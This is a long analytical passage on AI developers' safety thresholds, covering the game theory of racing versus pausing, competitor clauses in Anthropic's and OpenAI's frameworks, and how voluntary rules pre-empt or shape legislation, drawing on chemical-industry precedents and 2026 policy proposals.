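A threshold low enough to cross lets a company announce the crossing. The announcement makes the company look honest about danger and its product look powerful enough to be dangerous. The two impressions are especially hard to separate in hacking, because a model that finds flaws in hardened software is also a very good programmer, and programmers are among the developers' best customers.

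The suspicion that companies were advertising the danger of their models became prominent in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, instead of releasing it generally. OpenAI soon restricted models of its own. Critics argued that a company gets more publicity by calling its model too dangerous to sell than it could get from an ordinary launch. The restriction also makes it hard to test whether the model is as dangerous as the company claims, because most independent researchers can't use it.

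The reply is that these companies gave up revenue, which nobody does just for publicity. Amodei makes a general version of this argument in his November essay, writing that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. He gives no figure there.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the company lost the sales or only postponed them. Suppose that selling a model to everyone would bring in $300 million over three months, and a restricted release brings in $50 million. The company has given up $250 million, far more than the publicity is likely to be worth. But if customers spend $200 million of that in the next quarter on a version with filters, the restriction cost only $50 million, and good publicity could pay for it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June with heavy safeguards against hacking, so it may have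 recovered some of the sales it missed in the spring. A company short of computing power would lose even less, because it could use the idle machines to sell something else.

The risk alone can also justify a restriction. A company that expected even a small part of the harm that Anterola and colleagues estimated for a public release would have reason to limit access, whether it cared about the victims or only about being blamed. So the restriction is decent evidence that Anthropic thought the model was dangerous, but weaker evidence of why it cared about the danger.

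Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold in April because the company had dropped the category two months earlier. It could therefore restrict Mythos Preview, take the credit, and decide for itself when to loosen the restriction. OpenAI did have hacking thresholds, so when it announced in September that Astra had crossed the upper one, readers could compare the evidence with a definition from 2025. A written threshold makes it harder for a company to advertise a danger that doesn't exist, because the company has to show that the model meets a description it wrote before it had the model to sell.

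A developer that advertises how dangerous its models are runs the risk that a government will believe it and restrict them. In June, two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls that took Fable 5 off the market. A company that has spent months explaining how dangerous its models are is in a weak position to argue that a gap in their safeguards is minor.

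## How rivals affect thresholds and obligations

Whether a developer can meet its obligations without serious commercial harm depends partly on what its rivals do. A three-month pause does little harm if every rival pauses too, or if the nearest one is a year behind, but the developer could lose customers and staff if a close rival keeps going. Several companies have therefore included provisions about rivals in their safety frameworks, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for no longer implying that it would pause alone.

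### A company that holds back alone

Suppose two equally matched developers have each built a model that crosses a threshold, and the obligation is to wait until new safeguards are ready. Each can wait or go ahead without them. They share $100 million in sales, split equally if they make the same choice. If only one waits, it loses $30 million of its sales to the other. Each developer that goes ahead also creates a risk of a disaster that would set back the whole industry, which costs each company $20 million in expected losses. These figures are invented. Results are in millions of dollars, with the company's first and its rival's second.

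| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Company goes ahead | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 60 by going ahead and 50 by waiting. If the rival goes ahead, the company gets 10 by going ahead and nothing by waiting. So the company goes ahead in either case, and so does the rival, which faces the same figures. They get 10 each, when they would have got 50 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

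Going ahead gains a company 30 in sales and costs it 20 in risk, whatever its rival does. If waiting while its rival went ahead cost a company only 10 in sales, both would wait without any agreement. That could happen if customers are slow to switch or value the safeguards, or if the company has such a long lead that it would still have the best model after waiting. This calculation leaves out harm to the public, so a disaster that also cost the public $1 billion would leave both companies' choices unchanged.

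Anthropic has held back alone more than once, with little visible damage. In October, Amodei defended the company's record by saying that it had kept Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). At the end of November, the company announced a training delay that will last until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and its shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

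A rise in the share price shows only that investors did not expect the pause to be ruinous. They may have expected rivals to slow down too, since OpenAI was echoing Anthropic's call for guardrails at the time. Anthropic also had a reputational reason to act, because it faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. It will take months to find out whether customers leave during a pause.

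### When competition raises spending on safety

Competition can also push companies to spend more on safety than they would like. Tsoy shows how this happens among businesses that buy access to the same AI model. The AI developer first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each business over the fee. Each business then decides how much safety work to add, for example by collecting its own training data, and finally how much to sell. Accidents raise a business's cost per unit sold, and safety work lowers that cost.

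For two businesses, Tsoy's formula for the amount that one of them sells to each customer is

(2 − γ − 2c + γc′) ÷ ((2 − γ)(2 + γ))

Here c is the business's own cost per unit, including fees, and c′ is its competitor's. The symbol γ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can swap one product for the other. The business's profit before safety spending is the number of customers times the square of the amount sold.

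With 10,000 customers, a γ of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4 for both businesses, each sells 0.24 per customer and earns 576. If one of them spends 250 on a safer chatbot that cuts its cost to 0.3, and fees stay the same, its profit before paying for the work rises by 284 to 860. The gain is more than the 250 spent, so the work is worth doing. The competitor's profit falls to 514. Doing the same work would raise it by 270 to 784, so the competitor follows. After paying for the work, each business has 534, less than the 576 it started with.

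This is a prisoner's dilemma that favours safety. A business that becomes safer gains partly by taking sales from its competitor, so the two spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, and their customers benefit.

The mechanism works because an unsafe product costs its own seller money, so it protects much less against the catastrophes that Tsoy's analysis leaves out. The main analysis also includes only one AI developer, so we can learn little from it about how OpenAI and Anthropic affect each other.

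### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he does not see the race to powerful AI "as a coordination problem". He thinks some companies, which he doesn't name, are not far behind the leaders and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would rather wait together than race together, so each would accept an agreement if it could trust the other to keep it. That changes if the rival thinks a disaster is impossible and expects to overtake the company, taking 60 of the 100 in sales if both go ahead. A joint race is then worth 60 to the rival and a joint pause only 50. The rival will go ahead whatever the company does, and it has no reason to accept the company's offer to wait if the rival waits.

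Karnofsky expects that pausing alone in the present political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help other developers recruit and raise money. He also compares the race to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw, so Anthropic might make a joint slowdown less likely by falling behind. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future situation but doesn't trust anyone to define that situation in advance.

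Many others describe the race as a coordination problem. Anthropic attributes its policy change to a "collective action problem", and GovAI agrees that the problem is real. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the original policy as an attempt to go first so that others would follow. He warns that when a leading company endorses the logic of racing, others become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and those who want to press on regardless become bolder.

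If all developers want to slow down and distrust is the only obstacle, conditional promises and shared checks could be enough, but if some want to race, only a law or other outside pressure will stop them. Anthropic's official explanation fits the conditional promises in its policy better than Karnofsky's does, although he led the policy's rewrite.

Events since February give some support to the view that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. In September, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described a rare moment of agreement among the major developers about slowing down, while other forces still pushed for acceleration. But a company that intends to race also has good reason to praise joint restraint, since it loses nothing unless the restraint happens. And one unwilling developer near the frontier could spoil an agreement among the rest.

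A leader can also increase what other developers lose by waiting. Amodei argues for being at the front on the grounds that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the race because he finds even the best current practices badly inadequate. In the table, a faster leader would increase a rival's loss from waiting above 30.

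### Clauses about competitors

Safety frameworks have allowed for careless rivals from the start. When METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a developer might keep scaling up its models despite unacceptable risks if others were doing so and the developer had tried every way to stop them, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

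According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 replaced the emergency with a broader condition in a footnote. OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its commitments about rivals in 2026.

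| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
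| Anthropic, version 3.4: clear lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Anthropic delays as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| Anthropic, version 3.4: careful rivals | All rivals that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments for its safety | Anthropic matches or exceeds their overall protection, and delays until it can |
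| Anthropic, version 3.4: better safeguard | A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The old Anthropic footnote justified lower safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It set no minimum for those safeguards. But it did require the company to announce that AI systems, including its own, are dangerous, which gave the company some reason to avoid using it.

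OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets more detailed conditions. OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Outsiders could easily check whether OpenAI had made the public acknowledgement. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival is weak when the rival is very careless. If the rival blocks 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 20% and still be more protective.

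The condition about overall risk would therefore have to prevent most abuses, but whether a company meets it depends on how the company measures added risk. Suppose a rival's unguarded model adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Because attackers already have a good tool, another unguarded model might add only 50. A company could reasonably say that an extra 5% is not a meaningful increase. If four companies reason this way one after another, each satisfies the condition, but together they add 200 expected deaths a year.

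Such a clause also gives a company a commercial interest in judging its rivals careless, and it may have little evidence about their safeguards beyond its own impression. There is still a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, a company that keeps strict safeguards protects hardly anyone, and it may lose influence it could have used to improve the rest of the industry.

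Google DeepMind wrote that its framework would effectively reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (quoted in Anterola et al.). This statement doesn't commit the company to anything or excuse it from anything, but a company that believes the statement has a reason to let others adopt protections first.

### What version 3 changed about rivals

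In version 2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could loosen them if a rival proved careless. In version 3, it starts from lighter ones and must tighten them if its rivals prove careful or if it has a clear lead. GovAI identifies this reversal as one of the main changes. The reversal matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is the usual situation. Doubt used to leave Anthropic with the strict safeguards, but it now leaves Anthropic with the lighter ones, because version 3 requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals before Anthropic has to do more.

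Another reason the commitment about careful rivals is easy to escape is that a single careless rival with a highly capable model releases Anthropic from it. The commitment about a clear lead applies when no rival is close. A company loses least by waiting in that position, so a firm that cared only about money could make the promise at little cost. A firm that cared only about safety might make it too, since a delay by a clear leader doesn't hand the lead to someone more reckless.

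Both commitments also depend on Anthropic having, or being about to develop, a highly capable model, which it defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated research. Its November announcement was based on its overall rate of progress and not on any one model, so Anthropic could dispute whether either commitment already applies.

The duty to match a better safeguard is different because it applies to models of any ability. It takes effect when a rival's safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's and Anthropic could copy it for about what the rival paid. If OpenAI built a significantly better filter for $15 million and Anthropic could copy it for the same amount, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt. If Anthropic's systems were so different that copying the filter would cost $40 million, it would not have to, because the test compares the two companies' costs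 and does not count the benefit to the public.

This duty should still make a rival more willing to improve its safeguards, because a company that expects others to copy them has less reason to fear bearing the expense alone. GovAI calls the commitment a valuable addition and wants other companies to make similar ones. However, Anthropic needs strong evidence of what its rival has done, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards or how capable the models they use internally are. He regards the commitments about competitors mainly as a signal of intentions, with little potential for good or harm.

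### How Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause

The written terms of Anthropic's old policy could be severe. In May 2025, the company described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. If a model needed the third level of security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company would stop training models of similar or greater ability. If interim measures also failed, it would delete the model's weights, although it thought it would rarely need such strong restrictions.

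Version 3.0 removed this language in February 2026, when Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most on automated AI research. The recommendations call for controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, while Anthropic's plans are mostly research projects, monitoring and reports.

Anthropic argues that the public faces the total risk from all developers, so one company's restraint can make matters worse. If it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The footnote in its old policy allowed Anthropic to act only once a rival had passed a threshold without proper safeguards, or was about to. The rewritten policy removed that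 condition.

Karnofsky's reason for not waiting is that unachievable targets were already distorting what staff worked on. He thinks Anthropic should have made the change sooner.

Cooperation would also make some industry safeguards cheaper. Anthropic says a developer's security needs to be strong enough to stop the most capable plausible thieves who are not part of a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to protect their model weights from one another, whereas a company acting alone has to defend against everyone. The security a company needs therefore depends on how many others have agreed to the rules.

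Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy but should still answer for having made it. Mowshowitz quotes him calling it "obviously unworkable", given what Anthropic is trying to do, and saying that people who break promises should be held accountable. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he doesn't want it to pause just because its policy once required it, which he thinks would look like self-sabotage.

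Habryka complains that Anthropic benefited from people's belief that its policy was binding. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. But Habryka says its staff often dismissed or insulted people who predicted it would do so once keeping the promise became a burden, and that the company enjoyed more goodwill as a result.

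Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that the company is responsible for that impression. But he says he always thought of the policy as a first version, and would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat it as sacred.

Mowshowitz also thinks it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the rule quietly on the day it mattered. However, he believes that only statements of intent remain, and that Anthropic will be able to excuse almost any risk by pointing to a worse competitor. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that significantly hurts its own interests. The delay Anthropic announced in November may be the first candidate, although a pause of a few weeks while its share price rises would be a weak test.

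GovAI published a more favourable verdict, though its analysts Williams and Freund were rather negative at first. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. This worries them less than it worries others because they had doubted that the company would ever pause, and because the footnote had already made its promise to pause conditional. They prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

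Their first larger worry is that other companies, which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken their promises without adding the new reports and goals that Anthropic introduced as compensation. Their second is that Anthropic's efforts on regulation were lagging, although its own argument implies that it should push hard for regulation if it really believes that no company can solve the problem alone. Amodei has since proposed legislation. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. Those would have been fairly little burden, so competition doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

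### A common minimum

Shared thresholds are an obvious remedy if companies weaken their own for fear of falling behind competitors. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for each danger and a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold. They argue that today's thresholds are so hard to compare that a company can adopt weaker ones and still claim to be as responsible as its competitors, who then feel pressure to follow.

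A common minimum does not by itself change any company's payoff. In the earlier table, going ahead leaves a company 10 better off whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than 10 for going ahead would make both companies wait. If an inspector caught only half of the offenders, the penalty would have to be more than 20. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders could use the common thresholds to compare and audit companies now, but that enforcement needs an oversight body with the power to audit them and impose consequences.

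OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm results, so the same model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's. To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm per year, though with considerable uncertainty. They judge that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same harm. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anthropic has no hacking threshold.

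The baseline of $500 billion a year for cybercrime without AI comes from researchers who reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, across 859,532 complaints, so a threshold based on reported crime would greatly understate the danger.

They then estimate how often an attack succeeds. Since an attacker has to complete every stage, they multiply the stages' success rates. If an attack has five stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A model that raises every stage to 90% brings the total to 59% (0.9⁵), nearly doubling the number of successful attacks. As evidence of what models can do, they use tests in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

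Outside evidence supports the starting cost, but Anterola and colleagues chose illustrative values for the success rates, the mix of attackers and the effect of restricting access. A regulator who wanted to use their method would need better values for all three, and the evidence about restricting access is the weakest. This is a problem because restricting access is the main thing a company can do once its model has crossed the threshold.

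The researchers got furthest with automated AI research, which they treat differently because it has no single route to harm. They propose measuring AI progress, establishing its normal trend, and checking whether a model has broken it. Anthropic's rewritten threshold also relies on the pace of progress, and the researchers believe their version covers the wording used by all three leading companies. A shared baseline would prevent each company from choosing its own, but everyone would still have to agree on which years were normal.

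Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation for biological weapons as for cybercrime, but found too little evidence to complete it. They could use it only to identify what evidence is missing. Cybercrime produces hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, from which researchers can estimate how often people attack and what the attacks cost. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody has comparable records. There is therefore no common figure for checking a company's claim that its model's help with biological weapons is less than "significant".

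## Using voluntary thresholds to head off or shape stricter law

Only a government can impose a common minimum and punish companies that ignore it. AI developers have known since they first published thresholds that such a law might come, which gives them two reasons to publish. A company may hope that voluntary rules will satisfy the public, so that lawmakers leave the subject alone (regulatory pre-emption by self-regulation). Or it may expect a law anyway and want lawmakers to copy its rules.

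Preventing a law and shaping one favour different thresholds. To prevent a law, a company needs a threshold that reassures people, and it loses little if the obligations behind that threshold are weak, unless people notice. If it wants the law to be modelled on its threshold, it must be able to live with that threshold once it becomes compulsory, and it may prefer one that its rivals would find harder to meet.

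### Doing just enough to keep a law away

Some industries have been frank about wanting to head off stricter law. A technical director at the American home appliance makers' association once wrote that the only way to avoid regulation was to "move faster than the government". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) worked out when this strategy benefits firms in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Their 1998 working paper sets out the model at length, using pollution as the example.

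Their model has three steps. First, the firms in an industry decide how much to clean up voluntarily. They cannot reverse this choice, perhaps because they have built cleaner equipment. Second, consumers look at what the firms have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, they must pay to inform themselves and organise, and then to lobby against the firms, which lobby back. The strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. Third, the firms produce and sell under whatever rules apply.

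The firms can foresee the second step when they take the first. Consumers will stay at home if the voluntary clean-up leaves them at least as well off as a campaign would. Because a campaign is expensive, the firms can usually satisfy them with less than the law would have required. The firms therefore look for the lowest voluntary level Z at which

benefit of Z = benefit of the level a campaign would reach − lobbying cost − organising cost

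Suppose, using invented figures, that a campaign would produce a law with a strictness of 10 points, each worth $3 million to the campaigners and costing the industry $4 million. The campaigners would spend $8 million on organising and $7 million on lobbying, leaving them a net gain of $15 million (30 − 15). The industry would pay $40 million to comply and $5 million for its own lobbyists, or $45 million in all.

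Voluntary steps also change what a campaign would achieve. In the case Maxwell and colleagues focus on, each voluntary point reduces what the law adds by less than a full point, so the final level is higher. Campaigners also spend less on lobbying because they have less left to ask for. Suppose each voluntary point raises the final strictness by a quarter of a point and saves the campaigners $0.25 million. Each voluntary point is then worth $1 million to them if they campaign anyway, and $3 million if they don't. At 7.5 points they get $22.5 million either way, and the industry assumes they won't campaign. The voluntary steps cost the industry $30 million, which is $15 million less than a law would have cost it.

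The voluntary level depends heavily on how much it costs to organise.

| Cost of organising ($ million) | Voluntary strictness | Law | Industry pays | Campaigners gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 points | 45 | 23 |
| 1 | 11 | None | 44 | 33 |
| 8 | 7.5 | None | 30 | 22.5 |
| 16 | 3.5 | None | 14 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

If organising costs $25 million, a campaign isn't worth the money even when the industry does nothing, so the industry offers nothing. As organising gets cheaper, the industry has to offer more. But if organising is free, the industry would need to offer 11.5 points, at a cost of $46 million, and it would rather fight. The campaigners then get a law but end up $10 million worse off than when organising cost them $1 million. The three economists concluded that governments should be cautious about paying for consumer groups to intervene in regulation, because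 making campaigns too easy can remove the industry's reason to act first.

Maxwell and colleagues also proved that when firms pre-empt a law, both the firms and consumers end up better off than they would have been with the law, as the campaigners do in the middle rows of the table. The proof requires that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. It also compares the outcome with the law that campaigners would actually have won, which the paper shows would be too weak because consumers are numerous and each relies on the others to pay for the campaign.

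The result applies poorly to AI developers because voluntary steps are binding in the model. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework at a board meeting, whereas a factory can't easily remove cleaner equipment. Suppose the campaigners accept 7.5 points and stop campaigning, and a year later the public has lost interest and organising would cost $16 million. The industry can now cut its rules to 3.5 points without provoking a campaign. The campaigners are left with $10.5 million, less than the $15 million a law would have brought them at the start. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when American politics had turned against AI regulation. The company gave other reasons, but few people were then in a position to campaign for a law to restore the promise.

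Consumers in the model can see how strict the firms' measures are, but readers of a safety framework often can't. A developer could therefore get credit for stricter measures than it offers.

Firms that cannot coordinate find pre-emption harder. If every other firm has done a lot to clean up, one firm can do nothing and let the campaign for stricter law go ahead, because the others' efforts will still soften the law it faces. But each firm may accept a smaller share of the work if the whole effort would fail without its contribution. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so coordination should be easier for them than it was for chemical manufacturers. Sixteen companies made the same promises together at the Seoul summit in 2024. An industry might do this to pre-empt a law or to raise everyone's standards.

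Even voluntary thresholds adopted in good faith can postpone a law that would have done more. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Such delays may matter more for AI than for food packaging, because AI companies can release several generations of models in two years.

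### Evidence from chemicals and from surveys

Maxwell and colleagues tested their idea on seventeen toxic chemicals that American factories could release without legal limits at the time. Factories released 40% less of them in 1992 than in 1987, the first year for which companies had to report their releases. Maxwell and colleagues thought that publishing the reports had made campaigning cheaper, which in their model leads companies to adopt a higher level of control voluntarily.

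They also compared states, using Sierra Club and Natural Resources Defense Council membership per head to measure how likely campaigners were to act. Because people who care about pollution may move to cleaner states, the economists used membership predicted from factors such as education and voting. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. The Environmental Protection Agency had also asked companies in 1991 to cut the seventeen chemicals voluntarily. Releases of these fell by 42% over the next three years, and releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%.

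The pattern is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Educated states may have cleaner factories for reasons unrelated to campaigners, and nobody has figures from before 1987 to show what disclosure changed. The study by King and Lenox covered roughly the same years and found that members of the industry's voluntary programme improved no faster than other companies. If the threat of regulation drove the reductions, it seems to have affected firms whether or not they signed a code.

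Joining a code could still be politically useful. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide, whose plant caused the Bhopal disaster, had used its membership of Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. An AI company can similarly answer a demand for regulation by pointing to its published framework.

Voluntary thresholds can head off stricter law only if they reduce demand for it. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental measures reduce support for government action, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

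The researchers controlled what people learned about the companies, which avoids a weakness of the comparison between states. But the experiments measured opinions, and a legislator voting on a real bill also hears from lobbyists and colleagues. The finding about whole industries gives an AI company a political reason to recruit its rivals to a common code. One well-known developer that refuses to join would undo much of the effect.

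The results don't settle whether anyone is worse off. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that voluntary steps may bring smaller benefits than a law would, and that any benefits depend on companies taking real action. An official who takes a modest programme as a sign that the problem is under control may be right in some industries but not others.

### From company frameworks to statutes

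Some people behind the first frameworks said they wanted governments to build on them. Amodei told the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 that policies like Anthropic's were meant as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. Karnofsky's explanation is that this might work because officials find it easier to require something companies already do than to invent a rule and hope companies can follow it.

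In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have put obligations on developers of powerful models, companies that sell computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. AI companies strongly opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, said the law formalised what it and other leading developers were already doing.

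*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine documents up to June 2026: six state bills, the safety chapter of the European code, the Seoul commitments and an Anthropic proposal for legislators. All nine required companies to have and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. The most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law".

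SB 1047 contained the four common requirements, so the companies' frameworks had already influenced the bill that failed. In its second bill, California dropped the part that went beyond existing practice, including the shutdown requirement, which appears in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Legislators in New York and California also tried to require outside evaluators. New York removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added it in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, which only requires developers to disclose whether they use such evaluators.

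CSIS describes this as an emerging consensus in which governments and companies have influenced each other. A critic could describe the same record as companies blocking any requirement they weren't already meeting. Both accounts fit, and there are too few bills to tell which is right. The governor, the change of president and fears about China could each explain why lighter bills did better. Illinois is a partial exception because it recently approved a bill, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

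OpenAI's record doesn't clearly fit either motive. According to CSIS, in 2023 the company openly called for licensing developers of the most powerful models, which would have been a much heavier burden than SB 53. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation would hardly have asked for this. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. A company may prefer a strict rule that officials haven't yet designed to a moderate one that is about to pass, because supporting the first doesn't yet commit it to anything.

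A company's early choices carry much more weight when laws draw on its voluntary framework. When Anthropic decided in 2023 which dangers to include and who should judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, it was also shaping part of what other companies would later have to do. State laws have adopted the structure of the frameworks but not the thresholds, so developers still decide how much capability is dangerous. A developer that expected lawmakers to copy its framework would have had good reason to leave that decision to companies. It would also have had an honest reason, because nobody knew in 2023 where the thresholds should go.

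### When a company wants its rivals regulated

A law can also give one company an advantage over its competitors. Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the pre-emption model, explained how in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003), an article for the magazine *Regulation*. The chemical industry acted together through Responsible Care to keep regulation away, whereas one chemical company, DuPont, acted alone and helped bring regulation about.

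DuPont held patents on chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, until the late 1940s. By the 1970s the gases earned little profit, although DuPont was still their largest producer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for a 50% cut in production by 1999 because the gases were damaging the ozone layer. After strong new evidence of the damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop production by 1999 and sped up its research into substitutes. In June 1990 governments changed the treaty to require a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained more from the change than any other company because it was well ahead in making substitutes.

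DuPont's promise was more credible evidence than lobbying that a manufacturer could afford to stop, and if one could, governments could reasonably compel the rest. Lyon thinks this kind of signal improves policy when officials weigh the environment, profits and prices fairly, but can make it worse when they favour a domestic company. DuPont was pursuing its own interest, but it was also right about the ozone layer, and Lyon judged that the environmental benefits probably outweighed any loss of competition.

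An AI developer could do the same with safeguards. Suppose a filter costs one company $15 million a year and its less experienced rival $50 million. If the first company installs the filter alone, it is $15 million worse off. If a law then requires the filter, the rival has to pay $50 million and delay its next model, and $30 million of its sales move to the first company, which ends up $15 million ahead. The first company would support the law even if it had no interest in safety, and would want it to require the kind of filter the company already has.

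Anthropic's biology filters resemble DuPont's offer in some ways. Anthropic cut their cost to about 1% of the cost of running a model, which gave officials evidence that requiring such filters would do little damage. But it also published how the cheaper version works, which helps rivals catch up. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to burden its rivals, it would have published the cost and kept the method secret.

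Laws can reward early movers in other ways. The aluminium company Alcoa testified in favour of compulsory limits on greenhouse gases after cutting its own emissions by 22.5% from their 1990 level. An Alcoa executive said that any law handing out emission permits should take such past cuts into account. An AI developer would gain a similar advantage from a law that accepted its existing framework as proof of compliance but required its rivals to write new ones. So far the state laws offer no such advantage, because every large developer can comply with its own framework.

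### The proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each published a proposal for industry-wide limits. The timing was probably deliberate. Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their leaders had joined calls for AI legislation. In the economists' model, a campaign for a law now took less effort to win. But both had started earlier. In September, Amodei had called for slower progress, and OpenAI, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, had asked for shared international standards led by the United States.

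Amodei proposed a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. He argues that stopping or pausing AI altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and he describes its voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes to formalise.

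*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. This amounts to a series of capability thresholds that all developers would share.

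*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes limits that would rise as people gained confidence in safety and as human abilities grew. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI left open where the first threshold would be and what evidence would be enough to pass the check.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI has said it will publish how its own scores have changed. Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, unlike the word "significantly", but it depends on which text the company uses. It could also miss abilities that a model gains after it has learned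 to predict text, for example through practice at programming. A developer that made most of its progress this way could stay below the threshold for longer.

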